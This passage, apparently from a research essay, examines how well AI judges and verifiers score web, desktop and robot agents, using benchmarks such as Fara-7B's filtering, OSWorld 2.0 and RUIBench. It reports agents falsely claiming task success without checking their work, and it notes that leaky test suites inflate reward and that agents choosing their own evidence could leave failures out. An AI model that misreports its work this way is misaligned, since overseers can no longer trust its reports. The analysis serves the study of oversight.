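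Some errors that depend on the answer do little damage. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tests that missed bugs inflated a code model's training reward by 8.37 points, but its accuracy on new problems stayed almost the same. Anyone who relied on the training reward would still have overestimated the model's progress.

One defence is to make a good-looking process worthless unless the result is right. Tan, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Verifier for AI Agents*, score a model's answer, its reasoning, and whether the objects it mentions are where it points in the image. If *A*, *G* and *Q* are the scores for the answer, the pointing and the reasoning, the reward is

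*A* if *A* is below a threshold, and otherwise a weighted average of *A*, *G* and *Q*.

Convincing reasoning can't make up for a wrong answer when the model's answer is checked against a known correct one. But an open-ended web task usually doesn't have a known correct answer.

For such tasks, the survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) describes SmartSnap, a system that trains agents to collect screenshots that prove they have done the task. The judge then has less to search through, though an agent that selects its own evidence could also learn to leave things out. According to the survey, keeping a judge reliable while an agent trains against it for a long time is an open problem.

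### Filtering training data

A judge can also select runs for another model to imitate. Any bad runs the judge accepts still become training examples. But if a fixed set of agents produces the runs and the judge filters them only once, training doesn't push an agent to find more runs that the judge wrongly accepts, the way repeated rounds of reward would.

In *Fara-7B*, Awadallah, Lara and colleagues (2025) trained Microsoft's web agent of the same name this way. A team of agents based on larger models attempted automatically generated tasks, and three judges filtered the results. One compared the actions and final answer with the task, another scored the run against a list of criteria and required at least 80% of the points, and the third compared the final answer with the most relevant screenshots. After filtering and cleaning, 145,603 runs remained, containing about a million steps altogether.

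The judges' verdicts agreed with people's 83.3% of the time. They accepted 16.7% of the failures and rejected 18.4% of the successes. Those averages must hide large differences between tasks, as the acceptance rates show. The table leaves out attempts that stopped because of an error:

| Kind of task | Share of remaining attempts that the judges accepted |
|---|---|
| Tasks found by exploring sites from the ClueWeb22 list | 93% |
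| Restaurant bookings and orders | 84% |
| Shopping lists of 3 to 7 items | 60% |
| Shopping for one item | 36% |
| Flights | 19% |

At their average error rates, the judges would accept 82% of attempts if all had succeeded and 17% if all had failed. The 93% acceptance rate on exploration tasks is above that range, so the judges must be more lenient on those tasks, more accurate, or both. The acceptance rate for flights is worrying because it is barely above 17%. If the average error rates hold for flights, most of the accepted flight runs could be failures. Flights make up less than 2% of the training data, so these failures would do little harm to the whole set, but they could matter a great deal to someone using the agent to book a flight.

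False positives are usually worse than false negatives in filtering, because rejecting a successful run only wastes money. A run with GPT-5 costs about $1.00, including about five cents for the judges. Spending several times as much on checking would therefore be affordable, as would discarding more doubtful runs and generating replacements.

Rejecting too many good runs becomes a problem if the judges do it mainly on difficult tasks, because the remaining examples would then be too easy. Short tasks already dominate Fara-7B's training data. About 70% of the runs come from exploring websites, and the successful ones averaged five or six actions, compared with about 50 for a shopping list.

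### Scoring benchmarks

When a judge scores a benchmark, its false positives directly raise the score. The reported score is the share of runs the judge accepts, which is also the expected reward from the training formula.

Rosset and colleagues rescored Fara-7B and an agent based on GPT-5 with their Universal Verifier, which searches every screenshot for evidence on each requirement. They used three benchmarks of tasks on live websites, and compared its success rates with those from each benchmark's own judge:

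| Benchmark | Fara-7B, own judge → Universal Verifier | GPT-5, own judge → Universal Verifier | GPT-5's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | 74.6% → 37.9% | 90.6% → 71.0% | 16.0 → 33.1 points |
| Online-Mind2Web | 32.2% → 15.8% | 62.0% → 48.6% | 29.8 → 32.8 points |
| WebTailBench | 39.6% → 23.2% | 62.5% → 39.9% | 22.9 → 16.7 points |

Fara-7B's WebVoyager score fell by half, to 37.9%, when the Universal Verifier replaced the benchmark's own judge. If the Universal Verifier's verdicts are correct, the original judge accepted 60% of Fara-7B's failures and 99% of its successes. With those rates, the formula gives 0.60 + 0.39 × 0.379, or about 75%, so the judge's errors account for the original score.

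A lenient judge usually makes the gap between two agents look smaller, as WebVoyager's did. Its verdicts shrank GPT-5's lead from 33 points to 16. The lead would have shrunk to 13 points if the judge's error rates had been the same for both agents, but the judge was more lenient with GPT-5 and accepted 72% of its failures.

On WebTailBench, the benchmark's own judge gave GPT-5 a larger lead over Fara-7B than the Universal Verifier did, because it accepted 49% of GPT-5's failures but only 25% of Fara-7B's. For comparing agents, a judge's overall leniency therefore matters less than whether it is equally lenient with all of them. GPT-5 came out ahead on all three benchmarks with either judge, but uneven leniency could easily reverse the ranking of two agents of similar strength.

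The Universal Verifier's scores aren't the true success rates either, because it rejects many real successes. If it accepts 68% of the successes and 1% of the failures across WebTailBench, as it did on 140 hand-labelled runs from that benchmark, Fara-7B's true success rate there is

(0.232 − 0.01) / (0.68 − 0.01) = 33%,

which is closer to the original 39.6% than to the stricter 23.2%. The same correction fails for GPT-5 on WebVoyager. A verifier that accepts 68% of successes and 1% of failures couldn't accept 71% of any agent's runs, so it must make different errors there.

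Some failures under the stricter score also weren't the agent's fault. GPT-5 passed 63.5% of WebTailBench tasks under the Universal Verifier's process score, which allows for obstacles such as login pages, compared with 39.9% under the stricter score. A user would care about the lower number, but a developer deciding whether the agent needs more training should look at both.

### Can a weaker model supervise a stronger one?

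A judge doesn't need to be able to do the task. Gumbsch and colleagues used a VLM to train a robot to put a lid on a pot, but the VLM never controlled the arm. In Andrade and colleagues' tool-hanging task, the VLM critic only judged what the robot had done. In Zhou and colleagues' work on web agents, a VLM that could barely browse chose useful training examples for an agent that browsed better.

A much smaller model can also be the better judge. SOLE-R1 was weaker than GPT-5 in general but provided better rewards, though it first needed training on more than a million examples of reasoning about robot videos. Gumbsch and colleagues' small VLM similarly needed demonstrations and labels from outside before its verdicts were safe to train on.

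There is much less evidence for using a judge that is worse than the agent at recognising the agent's mistakes. Self-grounded verification made GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 more accurate at judging runs by an agent built on a stronger model, but the runs were recorded, so the agent couldn't respond to the verdicts. Andrade and colleagues also found that agreement bias got worse as the judge became weaker relative to the agent.

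## How the gap changes as agents improve

Much of the evidence that judging is easier than acting comes from agents that usually failed. The best agent trained with PAE completed a third of its web tasks, and the desktop agent in Andrade and colleagues' tests succeeded on 22% of OSWorld tasks. Agents have since become far better at tasks of that length. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 83.5% by June 2026 on OSWorld-Verified, the maintained version of the original benchmark. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% in August and the top system at 90.2%.

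Filtering can therefore do little to help on these tasks. But the tasks take a person only about two minutes, and agents are much less reliable on longer ones.

### What the OSWorld 2.0 scores measure

When OSWorld 2.0 launched in June 2026, the best agent fully completed 20.6% of tasks. In September, OpenAI's launch post *GPT-6 Astra* gave the new model's partial score as 72.6%. These two scores can't be compared directly, so they don't show that performance more than tripled in three months. According to the research group Epoch AI, an agent fully completes a task only if it passes every checkpoint, of which there are about 27 per task, while the partial score is the average share of checkpoints passed.

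The best agent's partial score at launch was 54.8%, which is a fairer comparison with 72.6%. The two figures still cover different tasks, because OpenAI used a subset of an August release that works without internet access. According to the benchmark tracker Steel.dev, that release changed both the tasks and the grading.

Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *RSIAgent*, list both kinds of score for several systems on the same 82-task subset, including their own. The last column below follows from the other two scores, since a fully completed task counts as 100%:

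| Agent | Tasks | Full completion | Partial score | Average score on unfinished tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M3 | All 108, June | 4.6% | 22.3% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | All 108, June | 20.6% | 54.8% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 82 offline, August | 34.7% | 70.2% | 54% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82 offline, August | Not reported | 72.6% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August, modified by Anthropic | 41.7% | 77.9% | 62% |
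| RSIAgent | 82 offline, August | 42.7% | 79.0% | 63% |

GPT-6 Astra's full-completion rate may be close to Opus 5's, but partial scores don't reliably predict full-completion rates. At launch, GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher partial score than Claude Opus 4.7 (49.5% against 48.9%) but completed fewer tasks (13.0% against 18.2%).

The highest full-completion rate in these sources is 44.3%, for Claude Opus 5. It comes from the leaderboard of Snorkel AI, a research partner on *OSWorld 2.0*. The same leaderboard lists Opus 5 at 31.4% with the same effort setting, possibly because the two runs used different releases. Full completion has therefore risen from about a fifth of tasks to between about a third and just under half.

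The last column matters most for judging. When MiniMax M3 failed a task, it had passed about a fifth of the checkpoints on average, so a judge could often have seen that little was done. When Opus 5 failed, it had passed more than half. The stronger agents' failures look more like successes, so a judge has to find what is missing from a largely plausible result.

### When mostly reading errors are left

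Agents now rarely fail at shorter office tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) covers 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. The agents received only screenshots and could only click, type and scroll. A program checked the saved files item by item and gave partial credit. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 all scored 98%.

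In Artificial Analysis's audit of seven models, misreading the screen caused between 48% and 100% of each model's lost points. Five models, including Terra and Opus 5.5, lost no points to errors in clicking, typing or saving. Opus 5.5 lost points only on two tasks that involve following a drawn line, and it scored 100% on the other 50.

The agents rarely reported these errors. Their instructions were to finish once they believed the work was complete, so finishing was a kind of judgment that it was. In 349 of 400 finished attempts that had lost points, the agent reported that the work was done and mentioned no limitations. Some of the flaws may have been small, since an attempt was counted if it lost any credit.

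Judges catch an agent's missed clicks more easily than its misreadings of the screen. A judge can see that a cart is empty, but to find a wrong number that the agent copied from a chart, it has to read the same chart. If the judge is a copy of the agent's model, it may well misread the chart too.

A second look won't always catch a model's errors. When Artificial Analysis repeated the tasks, between 29% and 54% of the losses for four models were on items that the model got wrong every time. The model got the other items right at least once, so a second look could have caught some of those errors.

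When the top models in Artificial Analysis's tests worked on the files with code instead of through the browser, they scored two to three points higher, close to the maximum, and the cost of an Opus 5.5 attempt fell from $2.90 to $0.94. The tests evaluated agents rather than judges, but the result suggests that a verifier with access to the files could find errors that a judge relying on screenshots would repeat.

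An invented example shows what this shift does to a judge. Suppose a judge accepts every success, catches 90% of failures that come from bad execution and catches 20% of those that come from misreading. If *e* is the share of failures that come from bad execution, then

TNR = 0.9*e* + 0.2(1 − *e*).

The judge below is the same in both columns:

| | Weaker agent | Stronger agent |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 20% | 90% |
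| Failures that come from bad execution | 80% | 10% |
| Failures the judge rejects | 76% | 27% |
| Success rate among accepted runs | 51% | 92% |
| Share of the possible improvement achieved | 39% | 25% |

The last row is the relative gap for the pooled runs. It equals Youden's index × *s* / *a*, where *s* is the agent's success rate and *a* is the share of runs the judge accepts. The relative gap shrinks here because the judge can't recognise the kind of failures that remain. A higher success rate doesn't shrink it by itself. If the judge had still rejected 76% of the stronger agent's failures, the relative gap would have risen to 74%.

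### Not looking and not seeing

An agent can wrongly report success because it can't see the problem or because it never checks. *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on which is more common. The benchmark has 30 simulated robot tasks, such as finding an egg under one of three pots and putting it in a basket. It gives two coding agents, Claude Code (running Claude Opus 5.5) and Codex (running GPT-6 Astra), 13 ways to command the robot.

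Reaching the goal did not end an episode, and the agent had no access to the official score. It had to decide for itself when it was finished. Bai and colleagues then gave a fresh judge the final camera frames that the agent had already received:

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Failed episodes that ended in a claim of success | 82.1% | 70.9% |
| False claims that the fresh judge recognised | 70.2% | 80.9% |
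| False claims made without another observation | 69.7% | 92.1% |

The 82.1% is a share of all Claude Code's failed episodes in one run of the 30 tasks, while the 70.2% is a share of only the false claims of success, on 23 of the tasks. If the judge did equally well on the other seven, it would have caught a false claim in about 58% of all Claude Code's failed episodes. In another 18%, the agent made no claim of success, and in the remaining 24% neither the agent nor the judge would have recognised the failure.

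Claude Code was extremely lenient when judging its own work. The published rates imply that it completed about 70% of the episodes and claimed success in nearly all of those, for a true positive rate close to 100%. They also imply a true negative rate of only 18%, meaning that it claimed success in about 82% of the episodes it failed.

Codex is the more informative case because the fresh judge used the same underlying model. The judge detected 80.9% of Codex's false claims of success, using frames the model had already received as the agent. Most of these mistakes therefore came from failing to use the available evidence rather than being unable to see the problem. This figure covers only failures, so it doesn't show how many real successes the judge would accept.

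Other failures are hard to see. When the robot folds a T-shirt, a 2 cm misalignment covers only about eight pixels in the main camera image. Telling the agent to look again wouldn't help much, but a closer camera might.

One comparison shows how false claims change as an agent succeeds more often. Bai and colleagues gave Claude Code three ways of sending the same basic commands. It could send one action at a time, send a fixed sequence, or write a short program that could check the cameras as it ran. Each condition had 90 episodes, and the published percentages imply these counts:

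| | One action at a time | Fixed sequence | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes | 52 | 59 | 68 |
| Failures with a claim of success | 27 | 24 | 19 |
| Failures without one | 11 | 7 | 3 |

With a better interface, the same model made fewer false claims of success, but its failures without such a claim nearly disappeared. The share of failures with a false claim therefore rose from 71% to 86%, which made the remaining failures harder to detect from the agent's own reports. The numbers are small, and the form of control may itself affect how often an agent checks its work.

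Checking individual actions did little to stop the agent from falsely claiming success. Bai and colleagues added automatic checks on whether the robot had grasped or placed an object, which agreed with human labels 88.6% of the time. In 60 episodes without the checks, the agent falsely claimed success in 14 of 16 failures. It did so in 13 of 16 failures when it received the results of the checks, and in 15 of 20 when automatic retries were added. A robot can grasp and place every object successfully and still put one in the wrong place for the task.

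Desktop agents in *OSWorld 2.0* also often submitted their work without verifying the details that mattered, and sometimes noticed a problem but carried on with the same plan. Error recovery and repair made up less than 7% of their activity.

### Stronger generators and harder problems

Better agents tend to get harder tasks, so it is difficult to tell whether a judge's errors are due to the stronger agent or the harder task. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) separated the two effects in text models. It used 15 language models both as generators, which solved problems, and as verifiers, which reasoned in writing and then accepted or rejected a solution. The problems covered mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning about short texts.

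Problem difficulty was measured by how often the 15 models solved each problem, with 64 attempts per model. On easier problems, verifiers accepted a larger share of correct solutions (the true positive rate), but difficulty had no consistent effect on the share of incorrect solutions they rejected (the true negative rate). One likely reason is that verifiers often work out their own answer and compare the solution against it. On a hard problem, their own answer is more likely to be wrong, so they are more likely to reject a correct solution.

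Stronger generators mainly lowered the verifier's true negative rate, which is the share of wrong solutions it rejects. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Harder problems can't fully explain the drop, because the comparison included only problems on which every generator had made at least one mistake. In the cases that Zhou, Xu and colleagues examined, wrong solutions from weak models tended to contradict themselves, while those from strong models tended to follow consistently from an early error.

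A stronger verifier helped most on problems of medium difficulty, where balanced accuracy rose almost linearly with the verifier's own ability to solve problems. On hard mathematics problems, balanced accuracy levelled off at around 65%.

These effects also determined how much filtering could improve the answers. With GPT-4o as the verifier, weak and medium generators gained the most. On a set of fairly easy mathematics problems, filtering narrowed the gap between Gemma2-9B and the larger Gemma2-27B from 10.3 points to 2.5. For the strongest generators, so many wrong answers passed that filtering added little.

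If the same pattern holds for agents, a fixed judge could accept more failures as agents get stronger and reject more successes as tasks get harder. There are signs of both. Andrade and colleagues found that agreement bias grows as the agent becomes stronger relative to the judge, and GPT-5.5 rejected 28% of the successes on *AgentHorizon*'s hard subset. But the text verifiers had no screenshots or files to consult, and most problems required them to work out an answer rather than inspect a result. The models are also from 2025 or earlier.

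### Does the gap close or reopen?

One view is that the gap existed because models learned to recognise a finished task before they learned to operate a computer, and that it closes as they get better at operating one. This fits the short tasks well. When agents score 98% on office work, even a perfect judge could add only two points, and a judge with the same screenshots could repeat many of the remaining errors.

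An agent can also close the gap by checking its work before stopping and fixing the mistakes it finds, which raises its success rate without making judging any harder. Codex seems to have room to improve this way, since its underlying model could recognise most of Codex's false claims when it judged them separately. But recognising a failure isn't enough to fix it. When Claude Code's robot automatically retried failed actions, only 2 of 32 corrections recovered a failed grasp.

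The opposite view is that the gap reopens whenever agents take on longer tasks. On OSWorld 2.0, the best systems leave more than half the tasks unfinished. At launch, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, but none that take more than 163 minutes.

A gap is possible when an agent's success rate is low, but it isn't guaranteed. Filtering attempts can't help with a task that the agent always fails, and a judge's errors compound when a task has dozens of requirements. The gap may therefore be largest on tasks of intermediate length, which an agent sometimes completes and a judge can still check.

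RSIAgent's results are consistent with verification being useful on long tasks, but they don't establish it. In this system, one model acts and a second, the verifier, inspects the environment without access to the first model's reasoning or memory. The first model keeps working until the verifier accepts the result. Before the test, the system practises on related tasks and writes notes. It completed 35 of the 82 tasks in full with these notes and 31 without them. The verifier was present in both conditions, so the difference measures the effect of practice, not verification.

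None of these studies measured how the gap within one model changes as tasks get longer. Researchers could measure this by having a model judge several of its own attempts at each task, then calculating its error rates and the gap separately for short, medium and long tasks. Repeating this with every pairing of older and newer models as agent and judge would show whether a change in the gap came from better acting or worse judging.

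Judging each run twice, first from the agent's own screenshots and then with access to the files, would also help explain why an agent missed an error. If a fresh judge finds the error in the screenshots, the agent failed to use evidence it already had, whereas an error that appears only in the files means the agent needed more than the screenshots to catch it.

OSWorld 2.0 already has most of what this test would need, including tasks of different lengths, scripted checkpoints and published runs. Eight attempts at each of its 108 tasks would cost about $63,000 at Claude Opus 4.8's launch cost of $72 per task, excluding the judges. If the gap is closing, newer models should gain less from their own verdicts at every task length, even relative to their remaining room for improvement. If it is reopening, the gain should shrink on short tasks but persist or grow on the longest tasks the model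 can sometimes complete.
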